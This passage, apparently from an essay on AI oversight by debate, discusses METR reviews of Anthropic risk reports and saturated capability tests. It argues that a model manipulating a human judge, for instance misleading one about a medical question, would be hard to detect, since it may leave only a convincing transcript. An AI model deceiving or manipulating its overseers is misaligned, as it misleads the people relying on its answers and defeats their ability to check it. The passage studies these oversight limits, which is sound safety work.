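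METR's judgment concerned sabotage and other catastrophic harm, so it is little evidence of how close current models are to the upper limit for persuasion. A model could be too weak to sabotage a company and still be able to mislead a judge about a medical question. The two findings together are troubling for oversight by argument, because its safety depends on models staying below a limit, and the reviewers doubt that the available methods would show when a model had passed it.

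A second review shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

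Even with that much access, METR could say only that it was plausible. Tests in this area are also becoming less informative. The blog post on the risk report describes Anthropic's best task-based tests as saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

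It is probably harder to notice when AI passes the upper limit in persuasion than in research. AI systems that speed up research leave code and experimental results that evaluators can inspect months later, but a system that manipulates a judge may leave only a transcript that reads like a good argument and a verdict the judge still believes.
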